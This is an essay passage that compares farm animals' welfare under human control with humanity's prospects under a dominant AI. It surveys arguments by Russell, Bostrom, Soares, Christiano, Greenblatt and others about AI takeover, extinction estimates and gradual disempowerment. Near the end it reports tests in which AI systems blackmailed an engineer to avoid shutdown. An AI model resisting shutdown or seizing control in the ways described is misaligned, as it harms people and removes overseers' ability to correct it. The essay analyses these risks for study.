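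A more serious objection, which left a gap in Harari's argument, is that a list of needs based on junglefowl and wild boar might include some that breeding has removed from chickens and pigs. Breeding has certainly weakened some drives. In a 2002 experiment, Christina Lindqvist and colleagues offered birds a choice between free food and food they had to search for, and red junglefowl chose to search more often than White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed.

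Many other drives have survived. In the 1980s Alex Stolba and David Wood-Gush released domestic pigs into a large wooded enclosure in Scotland. The pigs spent about half the daylight hours rooting and grazing, and they built communal sleeping nests, much as wild boar do. Crated sows still try to build nests before giving birth, and dairy cows will push a heavy gate to reach pasture even when they have plenty of feed indoors.

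Tests on today's animals give the strongest evidence of unmet needs in sows without a nest, pigs without rooting material and calves without company. The evidence that broilers need to dustbathe is weaker, since in many studies neither fast- nor slower-growing birds dustbathed at all. Their drive to do so may have weakened, or the litter may have been too poor or the birds too heavy.

### Hens bred to be blind

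Breeders could produce animals that suit existing farms, as an alternative to changing the farms. In 2008 the American philosopher Paul Thompson discussed the best-known example, chickens that are blind because of a natural mutation. Blind hens reportedly cope better with crowding. If only animals' feelings matter, egg farmers might benefit hens by switching to blind ones. Thompson argues that most people would think this wrong.

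The example comes from a 1985 study by A. Ali and Kimberly Cheng, who compared blind and sighted hens between 20 and 28 weeks of age. The blind hens did not peck each other's feathers or attack each other, and they had less damage to their feathers and combs. They also laid 12.7 per cent more eggs and ate 44 grams less feed a day. The two groups did not differ on measures of stress.

Later studies have found more problems. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (Hocking, Haldane and colleagues, 2015) compared birds blind from hatching, birds that lost their sight later and sighted birds. Sandøe and colleagues, several of whom worked on these studies, summarise the results, some of them before publication. Blind birds stayed together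 less and were less likely to eat or rest at the same time as the others. Some walked in circles, pecked at the air or bumped into other birds. Blind chicks had trouble finding food, and in one experiment nearly 30 per cent of those blind from hatching died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks.

| Adult hens | Time spent pecking at surroundings |
|---|---|
| Sighted | 21.2% |
| Became blind after hatching | 13.6% |
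| Blind from hatching | 8.2% |

Sandøe and colleagues think the 1985 results looked so favourable for blind hens partly because the sighted hens in that study were pecking and even killing each other. Blind hens fared worse than sighted hens in better condition. The studies also used different mutations, which may have effects besides blindness. Farmers might avoid some of the feeding problems, since Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* reports that one group of blind birds did better with hard drinking cups and with sighted birds to follow.

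*The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), the newest study, has revived the question of whether blind birds feel less fear. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it used the same strain as the 1985 study. A researcher held each bird on its back for 15 seconds, let go and timed how long it stayed still. Frightened chickens tend to lie still for longer. Blind birds were harder to put into this state and generally came out of it sooner, though by 70 days this was true only of the males.

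Blind birds may have been calmer because they couldn't see the person handling them. But the mutation also disrupts a chemical messenger that brain cells use, so it may stop birds from freezing without making them less afraid, as the preprint acknowledges. In that case, the birds would look better off in this test without being so.

### Whether removing the capacity to suffer makes a creature thrive

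The evidence suggests blindness is probably bad for hens, but some other alteration might work better. The British veterinary scientist John Webster raised the more extreme possibility of pigs with so little awareness that crowding could not distress them. He thinks such cases show that welfare can't be all that matters, and that we should respect an animal's *telos*, its basic nature, or "the pigness of a pig."

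Sandøe and colleagues reply that telos doesn't give him a clear objection. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin, who popularized the term in animal ethics, wanted farms to suit animals' natures, but saw no problem with changing those natures if the animals would be happier. A hen that hatches blind has the nature of a blind hen, and a farm that suits her respects that nature. Appeals to rights have a similar difficulty, because breeding a hen to be blind doesn't take sight away from her, as blinding a sighted hen would.

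They also argue that someone who cares only about welfare can still oppose using blind hens. Using them might be better than keeping today's hens on today's farms, but it could still be the wrong choice if it stopped people from developing better farms. But if an alteration did make animals better off, and nothing better were available, they think opponents would have to explain why it was wrong.

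A separate question is whether the altered animal would be thriving. The table uses invented figures for how a hen spends her day. It gives an hour of pleasure the same weight as an hour of distress and leaves out neutral hours.

| Hen | Pleasant hours | Unpleasant hours | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, crowded barn | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Blind, crowded barn | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| No feelings at all, crowded barn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
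| Sighted, good farm | 7 | 2 | +5 |

Blindness turns a negative balance into a positive one, but it also removes more than half of the hen's pleasures. A hen with no feelings also has a higher balance than the sighted hen in the same barn, zero rather than −2, but she isn't thriving in any sense that could matter to her. On Korsgaard's account, a body that experiences nothing has no good of its own, so none of the birds in a barn full of such hens would be doing well or badly.

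Removing suffering can therefore make a life less bad without making it good. Whether the blind hen, whose life still contains some pleasure, is thriving depends on the standard. She falls far short of other hens, but she could be doing as well as her own reduced nature allows. If animals are judged only by their own nature, however, breeders can make any animal count as thriving by breeding it to need less. A useful standard has to rule this out, for instance by also considering what the breeder could have created and kept instead. Nagel's injured man shows the same problem within a single life, since he too has everything that his new mind can want.

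According to Sandøe and colleagues, no commercial breeder had adopted blind hens by the time they wrote. Breeding blind hens might at least reduce suffering in crowded housing, a defence that doesn't apply to the changes breeders have actually made. They selected broilers for growth and appetite, which made the birds lame and left their parents hungry. This made the birds' bodies better suited to the business without much changing their needs.

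### Security as protection

Suppose a keeper gives a flock good food, plenty of space and long lives, but could stop at any time. One practical concern is that the animals will do well only as long as this serves the keeper's interests.

Chickens have already been through such a change. Farmers once had a good reason to let their birds out, because birds without sunlight risked rickets. Vitamin D in feed removed that risk, and most flocks eventually moved indoors for good. American farmers likewise gave up most of their horses once they had tractors.

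If a good keeper has a 2 per cent chance each year of permanently adopting a worse policy, the chance that the good policy is still in place after *n* years is 0.98^*n*. That is about half after 34 years and 13 per cent after a century. This risk would hardly affect a broiler that lives for six weeks, but the prospects of the flock's distant descendants depend heavily on it.

It is less clear that the end of a population harms any of its members. Like Clare Palmer, Bramble doubts that a species can be better or worse off in itself, and he thinks this would have no moral importance even if it could. If a farmer stops hatching chicks but lets every hen live to old age, the flock disappears without anyone being worse off, whereas slaughtering the flock early deprives each hen of the rest of her life. A keeper's power to end a population therefore threatens its members mainly because the keeper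 could do it by killing them or making their lives worse.

Laws can limit that power. EU farmers can't keep hens in bare cages, and most Indian states ban or restrict the slaughter of cows. But a slaughter ban doesn't oblige anyone to keep feeding the cows, and Indian farmers often turn loose those that no longer give milk. Many of these end up scavenging in towns. Farm animals also depend on people to pass and enforce protective laws, because they can't demand either themselves.

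### Control as a good in itself

Some philosophers think that dependence is bad even if the keeper never abuses it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. The slave may have to flatter him and watch his moods, but Pettit thinks that living at another person's mercy is a loss of freedom even for a slave who never needs to do this.

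This probably doesn't apply to chickens. A slave can understand the master's power and resent it, but a hen doesn't know that the farmer could order her slaughter tomorrow. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they can't form, revise and pursue their own plans for life. On his view, keeping them is not wrong in itself, but confinement harms them when it causes suffering or prevents enjoyment.

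Animals do seem to value a simpler kind of control. In an experiment that Susan Mineka and colleagues reported in 1986, one group of infant monkeys could get food, water and treats by pressing levers or pulling chains. A second group received the same things at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control later got used to a frightening toy more quickly and explored a strange room more. Since both groups received the same supplies, the difference must have come from having control over them.

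Results for monkeys may not carry over to chickens, but control over small things plausibly matters to many farm animals. A pig that can move away from a bully, lie somewhere cooler or root when it likes has some control over its day, and it doesn't need to understand who owns it to have that control. Cochrane could accept this control as a source of welfare, and a perfectionist could count it as part of living well.

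An animal's control over its day is separate from its security against its keeper, and farms can provide one without the other. Cows on open pasture choose when to graze, where to lie and which other cows to stay near, but their owner still decides when they die. A pet rabbit in a small hutch may be very safe but have almost no choices.

### Which farm animals meet the requirements

The last table applies four tests to typical farms. An animal passes on lifespan if it lives at least half its potential life, and on natural behaviour if it can do most of what its kind is known to be strongly motivated to do. It passes on daily control if it can choose where to go, when to rest and whom to avoid. It passes on security if something other than its owner's interests reliably protects its life. The cut-offs are matters of judgement. Suckler cows, for example, would fail a stricter standard for natural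 behaviour because farmers take their calves away before the cows would wean them.

| Animals | Lifespan | Natural behaviour | Daily control | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Broiler breeders | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pigs fattened indoors | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sows in crates | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cattle in feedlots | Fail | Partial | Partial | Fail |
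| Tethered dairy cows | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dairy cows with pasture | Fail | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| Suckler cows on good pasture | Borderline | Pass | Pass | Fail |

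## What the comparison shows about humans under a dominant AI

Some people who write about AI see a warning in the species that humans have pushed aside, while others take comfort in how chickens have multiplied under human rule. Both arguments depend on the assumption that an AI would keep, use or ignore humans for much the same reasons that people keep, use or ignore animals.

### The gorilla problem and the livestock reply

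Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas and humans still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), but human decisions about hunting, logging and reserves now largely determine whether gorillas survive. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future after building machines more intelligent than themselves.

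Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are. The first claim needs some qualification, because a lone human in a forest has little power over a gorilla. Human power also comes from tools, large-scale cooperation and knowledge built up over generations. But an AI could have all of these too, since it can learn from what people have written and run as many cooperating copies.

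According to the livestock reply, humans might lose control, but this need not be bad for them. Gorillas became rare, but chickens became the most common bird. Some gorillas have also done better recently, though their recovery depends on people continuing to care about them. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa grew from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, because people paid for guards and vets and tourists paid to see the animals.

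Harari, by contrast, argues that anyone who wants to know how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should start with how people treat animals. He concedes that the analogy isn't perfect but thinks it is the best one we can observe rather than imagine. A Financial Times reviewer of his book *Homo Deus* asked in *Planet of the Apps* (2016) whether computers will "treat us tomorrow as we treat chickens today."

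### The Darwinian honeymoon

The "Darwinian honeymoon", a five-step argument from 2026, is an attempt to explain how a dominated group can do well for a long time and then badly, even if those in power never become crueller.

1. Whatever is better at spreading and gaining power becomes more common, whether it is a species, a company or a state.
2. At first, the easiest way to grow is often to use beings that already exist, and this works best if their needs are met.
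3. Those beings therefore share in the gains from growth.
4. Later, someone finds a way to get the same output without meeting their needs, or without using them at all.
5. Competition favours the new method, and the beings lose what they had gained.

Chickens fit these steps fairly well. People gave them food and some protection from predators, and their numbers grew. Farmers had to let them outdoors and limit crowding until vitamin D, vaccines and drugs removed the need. After that, the cost of production shaped how the birds lived.

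Applied to humans, the argument weakens a common reason for optimism, that living conditions have improved enormously over the past two centuries. If economic growth in that period depended on healthy, educated workers, the improvement may be weak evidence of what will happen once growth no longer needs them. Harari made a similar argument in a 2017 talk, published as the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017). Even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built hospitals and schools for the masses, he said, because they needed soldiers and workers. He fears that elites will lose this incentive when machines can fight and work instead.

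The claim that chickens began with good lives is the least secure part of the argument. Nobody measured the welfare of farmyard hens centuries ago, and many of them must have gone hungry in winter or been killed by foxes. But the argument depends only on conditions having become worse in important ways once farmers could ignore more of the birds' needs. The lameness of broilers and the hunger of their parents are evidence that this happened.

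States also look after people whose work they don't need. Most rich countries pay pensions to retired people, partly because retired people vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its government still serves its citizens even though much of its income comes from oil. Several other oil states, which had weaker institutions when the money arrived, give their citizens much less say. This suggests that people can keep their gains after their work is no longer needed, but that it helps to have strong rights beforehand.

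The argument's author names human power as the main objection to it. People controlled chickens' food, movement and breeding, whereas humans run the governments and companies that are building AI. Humans can also see a similar change coming and pass laws about it, while chickens could not have noticed that vitamin D threatened their access to the outdoors, let alone organised against it.

The author argues that gaining power and living well are different trends. Farming gave the rulers of early states more power than any hunter-gatherer had, while many ordinary farmers probably ate worse and worked harder than their ancestors. On this view, humans should expect something to outcompete them eventually unless an unusual arrangement prevents it, such as AI systems that lastingly share human aims or a stable authority that can limit competition. This is a reason to doubt that lives will keep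 improving, but it doesn't show how soon the improvement would end or that people would fail to act in time.

### Bostrom's scenarios and the mindless chicken

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme result of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, people exist as computer programs that can copy and edit themselves, and activities such as play, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Programs that give up these activities and work all the time become more common, until little of what people now enjoy is left.

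He called the other scenario "the mindless outsourcers." Programs replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same job better, such as a module for arithmetic and later one for planning. Each replacement makes a program more competitive. If conscious experience depends on the replaced parts, the economy could keep growing even though nobody in it feels anything.

Yuxi Liu, who writes about AI and the history of science, used broilers to illustrate this second scenario. Humans now find the birds' food, keep them warm, incubate their eggs and protect them from predators. Breeders have produced featherless broilers, which need less cooling in hot countries, and blind strains also exist. A 1993 article proposed hens without brains. The sequence ends with meat but no animal, as in Winston Churchill's 1931 prediction that people would grow chicken breasts and wings separately.

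Broilers are a better example of what such a process might produce than of how it would happen. In Bostrom's scenario, individuals give up parts of themselves to compete, whereas people chose what to remove from chickens. Breeding also hasn't brought chickens very close to mindlessness, since ordinary broilers still feel hunger and probably pain.

Bostrom thought that only coordinated control over evolution could reliably prevent these outcomes. He suggested a "singleton", meaning a single top-level authority that could set and enforce rules for everyone. This could be a world government or a dominant AI, so his remedy works only if the authority values conscious, enjoyable lives.

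### What a dominant AI could use humans for

Factory farms exist because people want animals' bodies, eggs or milk. An AI has no need to eat people, and other uses of a human body seem equally poor. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm humans for energy, but a body gives back less usable energy than its food contains, so burning the food would yield more. A human also takes about 18 years to raise, while a developer can copy a computer program in minutes.

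Human work might be more useful than human bodies. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well, but the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a machine does an hour's work for 50 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay a person more for the same work. If food and housing cost the person $1 for each hour worked, she can't support herself, even though hiring her at 50 cents would cost an employer no more than using the machine.

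Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns about advanced AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that a capable enough AI would not need to trade with humans, because it could use the matter in their bodies to make better trading partners. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same atoms into something more useful, and he expects cow numbers to collapse if cultured meat succeeds. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

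The table sets out the main reasons people have for keeping animals and what an AI with the same reason might do.

| Reason for keeping an animal | Example | What happens when it weakens | Would an AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its body is the product | Broilers | Farmers stop breeding replacements | Very unlikely |
| It works | Plough horses | Numbers fall when machines are cheaper | Perhaps for a time |
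| People like having it around | Pets, riding horses | Numbers depend on owners' tastes | Only if the AI values humans |
| People think it has a right to live | Animals in reserves | Protection depends on political support | Only if the AI values humans |

The first row makes factory farming of humans less likely and weakens Harari's comparison as a prediction. It also means that the reason chicken numbers stay high wouldn't apply to humans. If an AI doesn't need people's bodies or work, their survival depends on the last two rows, as it did for the horses that tractors replaced.

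An AI that did want to keep humans might treat them better than farmers treat chickens. Giving chickens more room reduces a farmer's output. Supporting humans who produced nothing for the AI would still take resources, but the AI would have no output to gain by crowding them.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could burn living things for energy, and if it built structures around the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. Humans might also build a rival superintelligence, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

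Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, replied that the important question is whether the AI would be completely indifferent to human survival. He estimated that killing humans would gain it only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for keeping them alive could outweigh the gain.

His estimate is easier to follow if the cost of sparing humans is mainly a delay. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion into space by something closer to a month than a year. The universe is expanding, so each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and this distance shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume changes three times as fast as radius,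 in proportion, so:

share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion

A month's delay therefore means losing about 1 part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods that most of them don't believe in, and many other minor concerns.

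Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could decide who won. AI systems that were not yet very powerful might also kill people to secure their position, and some might have aims that conflict with human survival. These dangers depend little on how few resources an AI would need to spare humans after it has won.

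Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who agreed with most of this, questioned Soares's argument about rivals. He wrote that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with feeding that human, so an AI could prevent rebellion without killing anyone. He also thought it mattered whether warnings that everyone will almost certainly die are accurate, because most people care more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies. An exaggerated warning could frighten them into supporting a cause for the wrong reason.

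Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but that it might then replace humans with a version it liked better. People who protect nature might similarly alter it to suit their tastes or to end the suffering of wild animals. Many owners love their pugs, but breeders have given the dogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Soares also argues that making an AI care even a little about humans themselves is almost as hard as making it share human values in general.

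Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed forecast in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guessed that there was an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have some small motive to keep humans alive, and an 80 per cent chance that such a motive would be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, which gives a combined chance of 68 per cent. He also estimated how likely each cause of death was to lead to human extinction.

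| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The AI kills people to win or keep power | 5% |
| Total, rounded | about 25% |

In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expected about 35 per cent of people to die. His overall estimate of the share of people alive who would die after a takeover is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. He calls the topic very speculative, and each input is a personal judgement, so the arithmetic is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

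His definition of survival includes some bleak outcomes. If people accepted it, they could live in a shelter while machines boiled the oceans, or exist only as computer simulations of their brains. He estimated that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but that simulations might take only a trillionth, so an AI that cared very little about people might choose simulations. He does count people as dead if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve, so an outcome like that of hens bred to suit bad housing would not be survival by his definition.

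A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a small preference doesn't mean a small share of the budget. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the money on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued humans might prefer almost any other use of an extra galaxy, and then humans would get nothing. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2024. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, and the same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77, but a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

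Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to accept a small loss for humans' sake, not ranking humans slightly above nothing. Even people who try to maximise the total good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, because they also have views about how to treat those who already live there. He thinks an AI could plausibly have similar motives. His critics think these motives are peculiar to humans and that a very capable AI would be unlikely to share them.

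Human behaviour towards animals supports both sides. Concern for mountain gorillas was enough to save them, at a cost most governments would hardly notice. Concern for chickens is widespread, but most shoppers still buy the cheapest meat. Slight concern seems able to protect a group when protection is cheap and someone takes responsibility for it, rather than just wishing the group well.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate gives too much attention to unlikely cases. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep us alive. They compare humanity to someone about to drink poison who might, with luck, reach a brilliant doctor and survive paralysed from the neck down. They think even survival would be so bad that the chance of it is no reason to drink.

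### Whether an AI would treat people as people treat animals

The same society may put chickens in crowded barns, give dogs surgery and spend public money on gorillas. Power lets people do all of these things, but their needs, tastes and moral beliefs explain which animals get which treatment. The claim that AI will treat humans as humans treat animals is therefore based on a mistaken assumption, that superior power leads to a particular kind of conduct.

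An AI's conduct would likewise depend on its values, and developers have some influence over those. Gorillas and chickens had no part in shaping human motives, but companies select an AI's training data, reward some of its responses and test it before release. If developers succeed, humans could live with a system that is more powerful than they are and has the same goals for them as they have for themselves, a situation with no precedent in the history of domestication.

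Developers may also fail. Russell argues that the usual method of giving machines a fixed objective becomes dangerous as they grow more capable, because people can't describe everything they care about completely and correctly. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective may damage whatever its designers left out. Broiler breeding is a small example of the same problem. Breeders selected for growth, and the birds' legs, hearts and fertility suffered.

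Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives the machines a reason to defer to people. Suppose a machine assigns a 70 per cent chance that a plan would benefit people by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it would harm them by 15 units.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it first lets people stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

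The AI does better by leaving people in control only if it aims at what they want and they can recognise a bad plan. If it becomes certain that it already knows best, it gains nothing by asking them and has no reason to defer.

Since about 2020, companies have built most leading AI systems by first training them to imitate human writing. In a 2026 talk, reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell warned that these systems would probably acquire the writers' own goals of staying alive, getting rich and gaining power. He cited tests in which AI systems blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off.

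Those tests used scenarios that researchers designed to create pressure, so they show what the systems can do, not how often they would do it elsewhere. If imitation passes on human motives, it may also pass on human kindness, including concern for weaker beings. But the written record also contains cruelty and indifference, and an AI that learned to treat weaker beings exactly as people do might protect some humans and neglect others. Harari's comparison is therefore stronger for AI trained on human writing than for an alien intelligence, but this training doesn't make the factory farm the likely model for how AI would treat humans.

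Russell also warns against assuming that people can picture the danger in advance. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could wipe them out, because they don't know what a nuclear weapon is. The comparison with farms may therefore mislead, because it leads people to picture domination by AI as a relationship they already understand.

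### Why losing control could be a catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never build a much better civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He argues that humanity could suffer one by permanently handing control to an AI system, even if nobody died.

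The permanence of a dominant AI's control matters most. People have recovered from famines, wars and bad governments because survivors could change their institutions and try again. Under a dominant AI, humans could improve their situation only in ways the AI allowed. If it treated them badly, they would have no remedy, and if it treated them well but was mistaken about what was good for them, they might be unable to correct it.

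Ord and Bostrom think humanity could last for millions of years or more and settle other star systems, with many more people living much better lives than anyone does today. If an AI kept humans safely on Earth and used the rest of the reachable universe for something of no value, most of that potential would be lost. How bad this is depends partly on population ethics. On the total view, the missing lives are an enormous loss, but on the prior existence view, little may have gone wrong if the people on Earth live well.

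Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the observation that societies serve people partly because they need them:

- Companies need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend.
- Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.
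- Culture depends on people to create ideas and to decide which ones to pass on.

If AI does more of this work, each institution has less reason to respond to people. The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that no longer need income tax may have less reason to resist them. This can happen even if every AI system obeys its users. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, just as a farmer with a roomy shed loses out to one with a crowded shed.

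In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell describes a similar process. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, then managers, governments and universities do the same, until people have handed over the running of their civilisation. Russell adds that people who stop doing mental work may lose the ability to take back control.

The argument is strongest where competition punishes anyone who moves slowly, and weaker where people can act together. Voters could tax companies that use AI and share the income, or reserve certain decisions for humans. AI systems that faithfully served their users could help them organise and notice when institutions were ignoring them. Kulveit and Douglas's group would probably answer that such measures must be in place while people still have bargaining power. Norway's experience with oil also suggests this.

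### The case that such a life could be good

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI risk, argues that losing control of the universe need not mean having a poor life. If a superintelligence decided to give humanity some share of its resources, it would have no reason to use that share badly, and could provide health, safety and freedom about as well as the share allowed. He also thinks that people could still make their own decisions in a world that something else had arranged. The laws of physics govern everything in a human brain, but we don't usually say that physics forces us to do things.

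The comparison with physics is limited because physics has no aims and never responds to what people choose, while a superintelligence could change the conditions whenever people made a choice it disliked. Nesov's argument is more convincing for an AI that wants humans to run their own lives than for one that enjoys watching them. A zoo also uses its resources efficiently, but many of its decisions follow from its purpose of keeping and displaying animals.

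Iain M. Banks's Culture novels give a popular picture of the better case. Artificial minds far more intelligent than humans run the civilisation, while humans live for centuries in comfort, do more or less what they like, and can leave if they want to. By the standards of a full life, they have plenty of natural activity and mainly lack security if the minds ever change their attitude. A follower of Pettit would say that this dependence makes them unfree even if the minds never abuse their power. Others may think it a minor drawback, since every human already depends on parents, governments and strangers.

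Christiano's view lies between the extremes. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he said that a bad outcome from AI was "pretty bad" but probably not literally as bad as a barren Earth. He worries about whether people die and also about whether humanity will build an excellent civilisation. Soares doubts that most people would be satisfied with pleasant lives for themselves and their families if they thought carefully about what else humanity could have had. Shulman thinks survival is what most people care about. Neither Soares nor Shulman has tested this by asking people to choose between a secure, comfortable life under an AI's control and a riskier future that humans direct themselves.
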